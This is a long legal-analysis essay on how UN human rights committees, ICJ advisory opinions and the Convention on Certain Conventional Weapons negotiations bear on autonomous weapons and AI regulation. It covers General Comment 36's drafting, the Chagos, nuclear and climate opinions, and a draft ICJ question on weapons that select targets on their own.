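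The word "unless" places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. Suppose an armed drone that picks its own targets has done well in desert tests, but nobody knows how it would perform in a crowded city. Ordinarily, a critic would have to show that using it there would be unlawful. Under the Committee's approach, the state should not use it there, because it has not established that doing so is lawful. When the ICJ lacked evidence about small nuclear weapons in 1996, it left the question open. Under the Committee's approach, the same lack of evidence would have counted against the weapons.

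The members of the UN Human Rights Committee chose this wording in a debate on 3 April 2018, according to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018). The draft used the term "lethal autonomous robotics", which came from Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Heyns had since joined the Committee.

Some contributors wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Shany opposed one because these weapons, though they lack human compassion, also lack human fear and hatred, and can sometimes be more precise than traditional weapons. Another member, Olivier de Frouville, thought that a weapon that operated without significant human intervention and had incalculable consequences would be incompatible with the right to life anyway. He nevertheless wanted to delete the sentence about developing and using such weapons,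 because the Committee had no experience of the subject. Heyns replied that without that sentence the Committee would only be listing its concerns.

Sarah Cleveland proposed that states "must not" put the weapons into operation "until" someone had established that their use was lawful. Shany preferred "unless" and said that the Committee would have to drop the reference to development if it wanted "must". Cleveland answered that "must" was stronger and would cover development by implication, since a state could not use a weapon before establishing that it was lawful. The Committee kept "should" and the reference to development, accepting a weaker verb in exchange for wider coverage.

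Shany's summary at the end of the meeting read "developed or put into operation", while the published text reads "developed and put into operation". This small change may matter, because under the first wording a state should do neither, whereas under the second it could argue that it may develop a weapon as long as it doesn't deploy it. That reading makes some practical sense, since a state can hardly establish how a weapon performs before building and testing one.

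More importantly, the Committee did not specify who must establish that the weapon is lawful, or how convincing the evidence must be. Heyns reminded his colleagues that a 1977 treaty on armed conflict already requires legal reviews of new weapons. States carry out those reviews themselves, so a defence ministry could claim that its own confidential review was enough. The Committee could have called for "strict independent testing" here, as it did for Tasers and rubber bullets elsewhere in the same general comment.

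The Committee took a firmer position two years later in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly. It said police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly if the system can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This is an AI red line because no test result would make the use acceptable, but it applies only to assemblies.

### Children, policing and women in war

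The Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted General Comment 25, on the digital environment, in 2021, after a consultation that included more than 700 children. The committee calls on states to prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes, whether based on their actual or inferred characteristics. It also calls on states to stop companies from using emotional analytics, which infer a person's feelings from data, to promote products to children. For many other automated systems, it asks for safeguards instead of bans.

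In 2020 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD Committee) dealt with algorithmic profiling in General Recommendation 36, which is about racial profiling by police. It described a feedback loop that can arise when prejudice leads police to make many arrests in one neighbourhood. Police who use software trained on those records will send more officers there and make more arrests, and the new data will seem to confirm the software's prediction.

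The CERD Committee called for safeguards on such software rather than a ban. It said that before buying or using the software, states should define its purpose and adopt rules that prevent human rights violations. They should assess the effects of facial recognition in advance and consider a trial under independent supervision. They should also let researchers and civil society examine the code of profiling systems, which many vendors would resist.

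The women's rights committee mentioned AI as a disruptive challenge in a 2024 recommendation on equal representation, but the 2026 addendum is more specific. *Weaponization of Technology* (De Silva de Alwis, 2026), a lecture by the committee member who drafted the addendum, quotes a passage from it on AI that makes targeting decisions for drones and autonomous weapons. The passage warns of gender bias in the data and among the systems' designers. De Silva de Alwis adds that such systems might misidentify women and children. The passage raises "concerns" but prohibits nothing, so a state could not tell from it how much bias would make a weapon unlawful.

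The treaties these texts interpret do not bind the same countries. The United States has joined the Covenant, but China has only signed it. China has joined the conventions on children's and women's rights, and the United States has joined neither. Both have joined the racial discrimination convention, so of these texts, only the recommendation on police profiling interprets a treaty that binds both leading AI powers.

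### What states objected to in General Comment 36

According to Shany, some governments argued that new weapons were a matter for humanitarian law and outside the Committee's remit. Several asked the Committee to delete the sentence on developing and using autonomous weapons. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was also reluctant to keep it. He told members to keep in mind what the law was "rather than what it should be", according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018).

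The Committee's views on private companies and harm abroad could affect AI developers even more. It says a state must respond to foreseeable threats to life from private entities with reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. A state that fails to do so may violate the Covenant even if nobody dies. It must also regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people outside it. The Committee does not mention AI in these passages, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life requires states to regulate AI's existential risk.

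The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) shows that several governments opposed the Committee's approach to people abroad. The United States rejected any application of the Covenant outside a state's territory, arguing that it protects only people who are both within that territory and under the state's jurisdiction. France and Norway objected that the Committee was going further than the European Court of Human Rights. Germany opposed basing jurisdiction solely on the effect of a state's conduct on someone, and Canada asked the Committee to respect other states' sovereignty.

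The objections had little effect. The draft had covered "direct, significant and foreseeable" effects on people abroad, and the Committee removed "significant", which widened the duty. If a model developed in California posed a direct and foreseeable threat to lives in Mexico, the Committee would expect the United States to act, but the US government would deny that the Covenant protected those Mexicans.

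The members also disagreed about the precautionary approach. Shany called it controversial and said several states had objected to it. De Frouville had seen no strong objections and called it a cornerstone of international law. They settled on asking states to "pay due regard" to it, and only in the paragraph on the environment. The sentence on autonomous weapons doesn't use the term but has a similar effect, because under it states should hold back while the evidence is incomplete.

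### What weight the ICJ gives the committees

In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that the Congo had violated the fundamental rights of Diallo, a Guinean businessman it had detained and expelled in the 1990s. The judges said they should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because states had created the Committee specifically to supervise that treaty and because they wanted international law to be clear and consistent. But they said they were "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee.

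The judgment is often cited for the first statement, but deferring to the Committee was easy in this case because the judges had already reached their own view of what the Covenant required before an expulsion. They then found that the Committee agreed.

In 2021 the International Court of Justice rejected the CERD Committee's view that the racial discrimination convention covers discrimination based on current nationality. Qatar had sued the United Arab Emirates under the convention for expelling Qataris and barring them from entry. The convention prohibits discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin", and the parties disagreed about whether this included current nationality. In a 2004 recommendation, the Committee had said that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. It relied on that view when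 it accepted a separate complaint from Qatar.

In *Application of the CERD* (2021), the International Court of Justice held that national origin does not include current nationality. The judges relied on the convention's wording and purpose, and reviewed its drafting history, in which several participants had pointed out that every country distinguishes between its nationals and foreigners. The court said it had "carefully considered" the CERD Committee's position but did not explain where the committee had gone wrong. ASIL reports that the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction by eleven votes to six.

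The two judgments are compatible. The ICJ interprets a treaty by the ordinary rules and welcomes a committee's support, but it will not change its own conclusion to match a committee's. A committee probably has the most influence when those rules leave the answer open. This could give the Committee influence on AI, because the governments that negotiated the Covenant in the 1950s and 1960s left no record of their views on autonomous weapons. In *Diallo*, however, the ICJ gave weight to a view the Committee had applied in an actual complaint, and the Committee's members admitted in 2018 that they had no such experience with these weapons.

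### How an advisory opinion could adopt the text

If the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the right to life limits the development of autonomous weapons, the UN Secretariat could include the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 in the dossier, and governments could cite it. The judges would interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights themselves and might then use the Committee's view as support. In the 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, the Committee's practice helped the Court conclude that the Covenant also applies to what a state does outside its territory. If the Court adopted the Committee's statement on autonomous weapons, a government could no longer dismiss it as the opinion of 18 experts.

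Two people from the 2018 debate have since joined the ICJ. Iwasawa, who had doubted whether the sentence should stay, became a judge later that year and was president when the ICJ delivered its climate opinion. Cleveland, who had wanted to strengthen the sentence, became a judge in 2024. Because their views differed, their presence on the court does not obviously make the sentence's adoption more likely.

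A government that opposed adoption could quote the Committee's own debate. One member, Yadh Ben Achour, said that the Committee sometimes claimed the right to set new rules, even without earlier cases to rely on. Heyns insisted that the Committee was only reaffirming that states must use these weapons in line with international standards. He was right about their use, since the Covenant applies to killing with any weapon. But the Covenant contains no rule that a weapon is unacceptable until a state proves otherwise, and judges who claim only to state existing law would need another source for that rule. Supporters could not rely on the silence of governments that never objected, because the International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's silence about a committee's interpretation does not by itself count as acceptance.

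There is also a precedent for the ICJ being more cautious than a UN committee. In 1984 the Human Rights Committee wrote that states should prohibit the production, testing, possession and use of nuclear weapons and recognise these acts as crimes against humanity, but the ICJ did not go nearly so far in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

Even if the judges adopted General Comment 36 word for word, they would still have to decide which weapons it covers. The Committee dropped "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons systems" to cover more weapons. The wording might therefore include a ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments would accept a red line against those. The duty to prevent "reasonably foreseeable threats" is wider still. It applies to private hospitals and transport companies as well as to a company whose AI model might help someone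 make a biological weapon. It does not specify anything that the AI company must never do.

The general comments on assemblies and on children's data would give the ICJ a more definite prohibition to consider. However, they concern police weapons and advertising, not AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that people cannot shut down.

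## What legal force the opinions have and what states did afterwards

Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the obligations they describe may, because those obligations come from treaties and customary law. A party to the Paris Agreement that stopped preparing national climate plans, for example, would breach the treaty even if the International Court of Justice had never issued its climate opinion.

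Governments that dislike an opinion tend to blur the distinction between the opinion, which is not binding, and the law it interprets, which is. In May 2026 the United States objected to "so-called obligations that are based on non-binding conclusions", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The United States also argued that the judges misread the law, which is a legitimate objection. But if they read it correctly, the opinion's non-binding status does not excuse a state from following that law.

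An opinion can also influence later lawsuits. In *International Court of Justice*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Malhotra (2025) said that advisory opinions were likely to be "highly influential" on any court that considered the same issues. Her government had already seen this happen in the dispute over the Chagos Archipelago.

### How Mauritius used an opinion against the Maldives

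Britain and Mauritius both claimed the Chagos islands. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction to decide which of them was sovereign there. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised the General Assembly that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent in 1968, and that Britain had to end its administration of them as rapidly as possible.

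Mauritius also had a maritime boundary case against the Maldives before a special chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. The Maldives objected that the chamber could not draw a boundary with Chagos while Britain still claimed the islands and was not a party to the case. In January 2021 the chamber rejected this objection. It accepted that the 2019 opinion was not binding, but held that the Court's findings had legal effect and carried no less authority than findings in a judgment, because the Court had reached them with the same rigour. It inferred that the islands belonged to Mauritius and drew the boundary in 2023.

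Critics object that the chamber got around the rule that a state must consent before a court decides its disputes. Britain never agreed to let any court rule on who owned the islands, and it was not before the chamber to defend its claim. The Court had treated the request as a question about decolonisation, yet the chamber used the answer to settle sovereignty. The chamber's point about equal rigour is also doubtful where facts are in dispute, since nobody has to prove anything in advisory proceedings.

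The chamber's answer was legally reasonable. It did not order Britain to do anything, and its judgment bound only Mauritius and the Maldives. If it had ignored the opinion, it would have had to treat Britain's claim as plausible even though the UN's principal court had found Britain's administration unlawful. Still, Britain lost something of value without being a party to a lawsuit about it.

A state could use an opinion on AI in a similar way. If the Court advised that governments must keep AI agents from breaking into computers abroad, a tribunal in a later case might start from that duty instead of requiring the claimant to establish it.

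### The nuclear states after 1996

In the 1996 opinion the judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The nuclear powers kept their weapons. India and Pakistan held new tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006. The world's stock of warheads fell a lot, but mostly because the United States and Russia were dismantling surplus Cold War weapons, a process they had begun before the opinion.

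The Marshall Islands tried to turn the judges' statement on disarmament into a binding judgment by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Six of them had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance and did not agree to be sued. The other three cases failed in 2016 for lack of a dispute. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight on whether a dispute existed, and the president's casting vote decided it. The opinion had given the Marshall Islands a legal argument but could not give the Court jurisdiction, and the judges never said whether the duty to negotiate binds states under customary law.

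In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons tried a different approach by voting to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, possessing or using such weapons. It entered into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The opinion deserves some credit for this treaty. The preamble repeats the Court's sentence on disarmament negotiations almost word for word, and the Assembly had kept referring to that sentence in regular follow-up resolutions since 1996. But the treaty came 21 years after the opinion, and the more immediate cause was a series of conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The opinion's main gap may have helped as much as its findings, because the judges had not found a complete ban in existing law and governments that wanted one had to write it.

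### Resolution 80/263 on the climate opinion

On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/263 on the climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. Vanuatu and its partners had hoped to repeat the consensus of 2023, according to *Implementing the ICJ Climate Opinion* (Gunasekera and Chalali, 2026).

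In the resolution, the Assembly welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court". Saudi Arabia tried to replace those last words with "taking into account the views of the Court as appropriate", which would have let each government decide how much of the opinion to accept. The Assembly rejected the change by 97 votes to 34, with 26 abstentions.

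The sponsors had already made concessions to win votes. According to ICLRC, earlier drafts proposed an international register of climate damage and a possible new mechanism for reparation claims. It thinks the sponsors had to drop both to win over developed states, particularly in Europe. They also removed language on support for developing countries, which then lost them some sympathy elsewhere.

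The table summarises the reasons that some large emitters gave, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatically generated transcript.

| State or group | Position on the resolution | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations, and the Court was wrong to find a customary duty to protect the global climate |
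| Russia | Against | States do not owe climate duties to the whole international community, and 1.5°C is a political goal |
| Saudi Arabia | Against | The text suggests new obligations and sets up follow-up to an opinion that binds nobody |
| India | Abstained | The text treats the opinion as almost binding and never mentions climate finance |
| European Union | In favour | The opinion is authoritative, but the follow-up should not judge any state's responsibility |
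| Brazil | In favour | The Court clarified obligations and did not create them |
| Canada | In favour | Customary law on climate change is not yet fully developed |

China was not among the eight opponents. It co-sponsored an unsuccessful amendment that would have added the Paris Agreement's provisions on finance.

A large majority for a resolution can help prove a customary rule because it is evidence that states accept the rule as law. Several governments tried to stop their votes from being used this way. Timor-Leste voted in favour but said this did not mean it accepted the text as customary law. Australia said its support did not mean it agreed with every element of the opinion. Russia argued that the divided vote ruled out any claim of general acceptance. That goes too far, since 141 states voted for a text calling on everyone to comply. But a judge who relied on the vote to prove a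 disputed customary duty would have to address these statements.

The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance compliance, due in the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly will discuss the opinion again the following year. The report is not allowed to attribute responsibility to any state. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticises this limit because it also prevents the report from assessing whether states comply. Vanuatu's legal counsel is more positive. In an article by Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who work for a youth climate campaign, she describes the resolution as a framework for dealing with harm that the Court left to politicians, though the framework so far consists only of the report and the later discussion.

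### Israel and the opinions on Palestine

Israel has been the subject of three advisory opinions since 2004, and it has rejected the main findings of all of them.

After the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave its 2004 opinion on the wall in occupied Palestinian territory, Israel kept building. The next year, Israel's Supreme Court said it would give full weight to the ICJ's interpretation of international law. But it did not accept the conclusion that the wall was unlawful along its whole route in the territory, because it thought the ICJ had lacked facts about Israel's security. It examined the route section by section and told the government to reconsider a stretch around one settlement. Little of this can be credited to the opinion, since the Israeli court had ordered changes to another stretch nine days before the opinion was issued.

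The Assembly also created a register of the damage the wall had caused. It has collected tens of thousands of claims but cannot award compensation, so a climate register might not have paid anyone either.

In July 2024 the Court advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. That September the Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave within twelve months. Israel stayed and approved new settlements in 2025. A third opinion, in October 2025, covered Israel's duties towards the UN and humanitarian aid, including a duty to respect the UN's premises. The Assembly supported the opinion in December. In January 2026 Israeli crews demolished buildings at the UN refugee agency's compound in East Jerusalem.

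An opinion is therefore unlikely to change the conduct of a government that thinks its security is at stake and has a powerful ally. Only the Security Council could impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and the United States can veto them. States that lead in AI development would be in a similar position, and two of them can veto sanctions themselves.

### How opinions have influenced conduct elsewhere

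Advisory opinions have had more influence on governments that were less determined to resist them or were not their main target. They can exert influence through litigation, negotiation, domestic law and reputation, though the evidence is uneven.

The climate opinion has been used most actively in litigation. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries. They describe a cycle in which national cases help shape international rulings, which lawyers then use in new national cases. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law organisation, published guidance on using the opinion in lawsuits about company conduct, finance and governments that weaken climate rules. Ten Australians relied on the opinion in a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee that seeks a plan to phase out coal and gas exports (Law Gazette, 2026).

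The results so far are modest. The European Court of Human Rights cited the climate opinion in October 2025, in a case about Norwegian oil exploration, but found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch government had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. That ruling rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, so the opinion was at most a supporting argument. Courts in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and South Korea had found national climate policies inadequate before the opinion, so it did not start this trend. Williamson (2026) lists those earlier rulings among the decade's groundbreaking decisions. Setzer and Higham warn that winning a climate case does not automatically change policy.

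Chagos is the best example of an opinion that affected negotiations. In 2019 the Assembly gave Britain six months to leave, and Britain ignored the deadline. But after the 2021 judgment the British position seemed to soften, and in November 2022 the government announced talks with Mauritius (Ekins, 2024, *The International Court of Justice's ruling on Israel-Palestine is a big test*). In May 2025 the two countries signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty and let Britain keep the military base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. The treaty still had to be ratified before the islands could be transferred. British ministers defended it partly by warning that a court might otherwise make a binding ruling that endangered the base. They may have overstated that danger to win support for the treaty, but it is hard to see why Britain would have negotiated at all if the legal position had stayed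 as it was in 2015.

The clearest case in domestic law comes from Ireland. For years, Irish governments had said that European Union trade rules prevented them from banning goods from Israeli settlements. In its 2024 opinion, the Court said that states must not help to maintain the situation. The Irish government then said that the legal context had changed, and in 2025 it published a draft bill to ban such imports. In the other direction, New Zealand's government has announced a law to shield companies from climate liability, according to Setzer and Higham, although it is responding to lawsuits in general rather than to an advisory opinion.

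The effect on reputation is the hardest to measure. Belhaj (2026) argues that the climate opinion works mainly by changing what counts as legitimate and making it politically harder to do nothing. A barristers' paper, Keating Chambers' *Greenwashing or a new era*, is more sceptical, arguing that advisory opinions have advanced the law without much political impact. Opponents' behaviour provides some evidence for Belhaj's view. The US government urged other countries to press Vanuatu over the 2026 resolution, according to an Associated Press report cited in Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. It would have had little reason to do so if it expected the vote to do it no harm. In 2021 the UN's postal agency stopped recognising British stamps for the Chagos islands, which did Britain little harm but was an awkward sign of how isolated it had become.

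### Is the procedure overused?

Some governments think the Assembly now asks for opinions too readily and the Court is too willing to give them, and they object partly on grounds of consent. In the proceedings that led to the 2024 opinion, the United Kingdom (2023) asked the Court to decline because Israel and the Palestinians had agreed to settle their conflict by negotiation and had never given the Court jurisdiction over it. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory* also argues that the Court should have refused. Other governments, including Ireland and France, wanted the Court to answer, according to the campaign group ICJP.

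The think tank Policy Exchange, in its July 2026 report *Litigating Climate Change*, describes the climate opinion as the latest in a line of politically driven decisions that includes the nuclear and Chagos opinions. In a foreword, the former Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, writes that the Court "appears to have placed the world's economy under judicial superintendence". He calls the expanding use of advisory jurisdiction a real and urgent problem.

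*Climate change reparations could wreck Britain* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), by a co-author of the report, warns that an island state could take the Court's findings to a tribunal and ask for a binding judgment against Britain. The Court found that the Law of the Sea Convention imposes climate duties, and the Convention lets states sue each other without further consent. The article puts Britain's possible bill at £4.24 trillion. Policy Exchange wants Britain to withdraw its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, seek to renegotiate the Convention, and state publicly that advisory opinions do not bind it.

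The mechanism he describes is real, and the Maldives case shows how it can work. His sum is much less convincing. He takes an academic estimate that high-carbon countries owe low-carbon ones $192 trillion and assigns 3 per cent of it to Britain. A court could not calculate damages this way, because the claimant would have to trace a particular loss to a British breach.

Withdrawal would also protect Britain less than it seems. *Starmer must not kotow to the ICJ on climate change* (The Spectator Australia, 2025), also critical of the Court, points out that Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction already excludes events before 1987, and so most of the Industrial Revolution's emissions. It also excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members, including Vanuatu and Tuvalu.

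The numbers only partly support the claim that advisory opinions are overused. Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy*, calls the number of requests low, and by early 2023 the Court had received only about one every three years since it opened. She classes just two of them, both about nuclear weapons, as asked purely for the international community's benefit. The Court has given four more opinions since July 2024, so the pace has picked up.

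Hofbauer also defends the procedure on principle. By her count, 125 states have addressed the Court in advisory proceedings and 104 in lawsuits, even though there have been far fewer advisory proceedings. She considers it an advantage that the procedure does not require a reluctant respondent's consent, which is what the critics object to. Which side is right depends on the request. When every state has the duty in question and many share in causing the harm, as with the climate, the Court's power to explain the law cannot reasonably depend on one government's consent. Chagos was different because two states claimed the same islands, and one of them had good reason to think it was the real defendant.

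Britain's record weakens its part of the complaint. It supported the request for the climate opinion in 2023, then argued before the Court that the Paris Agreement contained all its climate obligations. The Court rejected that argument, and Britain later voted for the resolution welcoming the opinion.

Governments that are more worried about lawsuits than about advisory opinions have a narrower option than Policy Exchange's. In 2017, a few months after the Marshall Islands case ended, Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members of the Security Council also consent to the case. A state with a large AI industry that accepts the Court's jurisdiction could add a similar exclusion for AI before anyone requested an opinion. The General Assembly could still request an opinion and the Court could still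 give one, but other states would find it much harder to use that opinion to win a judgment against the state at the Court.

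## Autonomous weapons: what the Court could be asked and could answer

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, are the AI subject that most resembles the 1996 nuclear weapons question. No treaty bans these weapons as a class, and some armies already have them. Jaymanne's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a paper in the University of Aberdeen's postgraduate journal, proposes that the International Court of Justice rule on their legality before they fully replace human combatants.

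### Jaymanne's proposal

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court assessed the effects of a nuclear explosion against humanitarian law. Jaymanne wants the Court to assess autonomy in the same way, arguing that the legal problem is the lack of human judgement rather than the weapon's firepower.

Much of the argument concerns situations that change quickly. A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins the fighting becomes a lawful target, but stops being one after giving up. Jaymanne doubts that software would recognise the change, especially if it had identified the person as a target from earlier behaviour. After a wrongful strike, investigators may not be able to tell why the system attacked. Prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, so it might be impossible to convict anyone, a problem lawyers call the responsibility gap.

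Jaymanne acknowledges that autonomous weapons can be fast and precise and can keep their operators out of danger, but is pessimistic about getting a clear answer from the Court. In 1996 the Court called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law but would not say that using them was always illegal.

The proposal doesn't include a draft question or identify the body that should ask it. It also leaves open whether the Court should rule in a lawsuit or give an advisory opinion.

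Some of its examples are also doubtful. Jaymanne calls HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, autonomous, but its crew fires at coordinates that people have chosen. Lavender, another example, is software that suggested people for the Israeli army to attack. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a better example because it can circle until it detects a radar and then attack it without human approval.

Jaymanne doubts that the Court would give a definite ruling, and considers only two possibilities if it did, that it would accept the continued use of autonomous weapons or outlaw them altogether. The judges could also find that the law forbids some uses and allows others. This seems more probable, because attacking a radar raises different problems from hunting for people in a town.

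### Where the negotiations stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the group deleted references to design, development, predictability and ethics.

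On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, and China abstained. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although some news reports describe it as a decision of the Assembly itself. The full Assembly normally takes the final vote in December.

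The earlier figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

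Support has been stable since 2024, while the demands have grown. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the 2025 resolution asked the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

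The opposition was wider than those three. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. The article also says diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks. Some observers think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026).

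### Two proposed bans and the case against them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a special role in humanitarian law. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on what other autonomous weapons may target and on where and when armies may use them.

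A system is unpredictable in this sense if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The ban on targeting people would cover any system that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC says in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. The victims could include wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

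The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the danger of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

According to the working paper, the ban on unpredictable systems reflects the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. But the paper describes the new rules it proposes, including the ban on targeting people, as "additional and complementary" to existing law. Opponents would quote that phrase to judges who claim only to state the law as it is.

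Russia says existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to AI weapons, that he saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. These remarks come from an automatically generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

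The American delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply and what states should do to comply. That request makes it awkward for the United States to argue that an advisory opinion would be pointless, since the Court explains existing rules. The United States could still argue that military and legal experts would explain them better.

### A question for the Court

No government is known to have proposed a question on autonomous weapons for the Court. The draft question below is an illustration, and the predicted answers are inferred mainly from the Court's reasoning in 1996.

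> What does existing international law require of a state that uses, in armed conflict, a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention? In what circumstances does that law prohibit such use, in particular if the users cannot anticipate and limit the system's effects, or if the system is designed to attack people?

The draft question covers requirements as well as prohibitions, so the judges would still have requirements to explain if they found no complete ban. It also names the two groups of weapons that the ICRC wants banned, which makes it harder for the judges to answer only in general terms.

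The General Assembly would have to request the opinion, because the Court placed the legality of weapons outside the competence of specialised agencies. The October vote suggests that sponsors could find a majority, but some of the 163 states that voted in favour might not support a request. At the September meeting, South Africa supported a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the discussion outside the convention, and India objected to parallel sets of rules.

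### Would the Court find a specific permission or ban?

In 1996 the Court first looked for a rule that specifically permitted nuclear weapons. It found none, but said this did not settle whether they were legal, because international law makes a weapon illegal only by prohibiting it. The Court would almost certainly say the same about autonomous weapons, however it defined autonomy. The expert group's text does not authorise these weapons either, because it is not binding.

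The Court next looked for a specific prohibition and found no comprehensive one. A general ban on autonomous weapons is even less likely to exist. A broad definition of these weapons would cover some that armed forces have long accepted. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's closing day, the chair explained that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. That definition could include a warship's missile defences, even if the crew usually approves each shot. Navies have used such defences for decades, so the Court could not plausibly find that custom forbids them.

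If the definition covered only systems that attack people, this practice would no longer count against a ban. The sponsors would still have to show that states refrain from using such systems because they believe the law requires it. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines would help with a few designs. It defines these mines in almost the same words as the ICRC's proposed ban, so a mine that used AI to recognise soldiers could be illegal for states that have joined the convention. The convention would not cover a drone, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

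The UN votes are unlikely to prove that a customary ban exists. In 1996 the judges gave limited weight to resolutions that declared nuclear weapons illegal, because many states had voted against them or abstained. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents, but they call for new rules, which suggests that the rules do not exist yet. Türkiye also put on record that accepting the expert group's text did not mean it recognised the provisions as settled custom.

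### Distinguishing civilians from combatants

The Court said in 1996 that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. This rule would very probably make it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon if its users cannot direct it at military targets or limit its effects. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable systems would therefore largely be existing law. The judges could still reach this finding even though predictability was deleted from the expert group's text, because they could derive it from the older rule.

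It is less certain how the judges would treat a system that usually distinguishes fighters from civilians correctly. Suppose a system correctly identifies 98 per cent of fighters and mistakes 2 per cent of civilians for fighters. In a frontline area with 500 fighters and 10 civilians, it selects about 490 fighters and probably no civilians. In a town with 50 fighters and 5,000 civilians, it selects about 49 fighters and 100 civilians, so about two in three of its targets are civilians.

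An autonomous weapon with the same software and error rates could be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another, so the Court would probably not classify a system as lawful or unlawful from a test score. It would be more likely to say that a state must know how the system performs in the conditions where it will be used, and must not use it where it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants.

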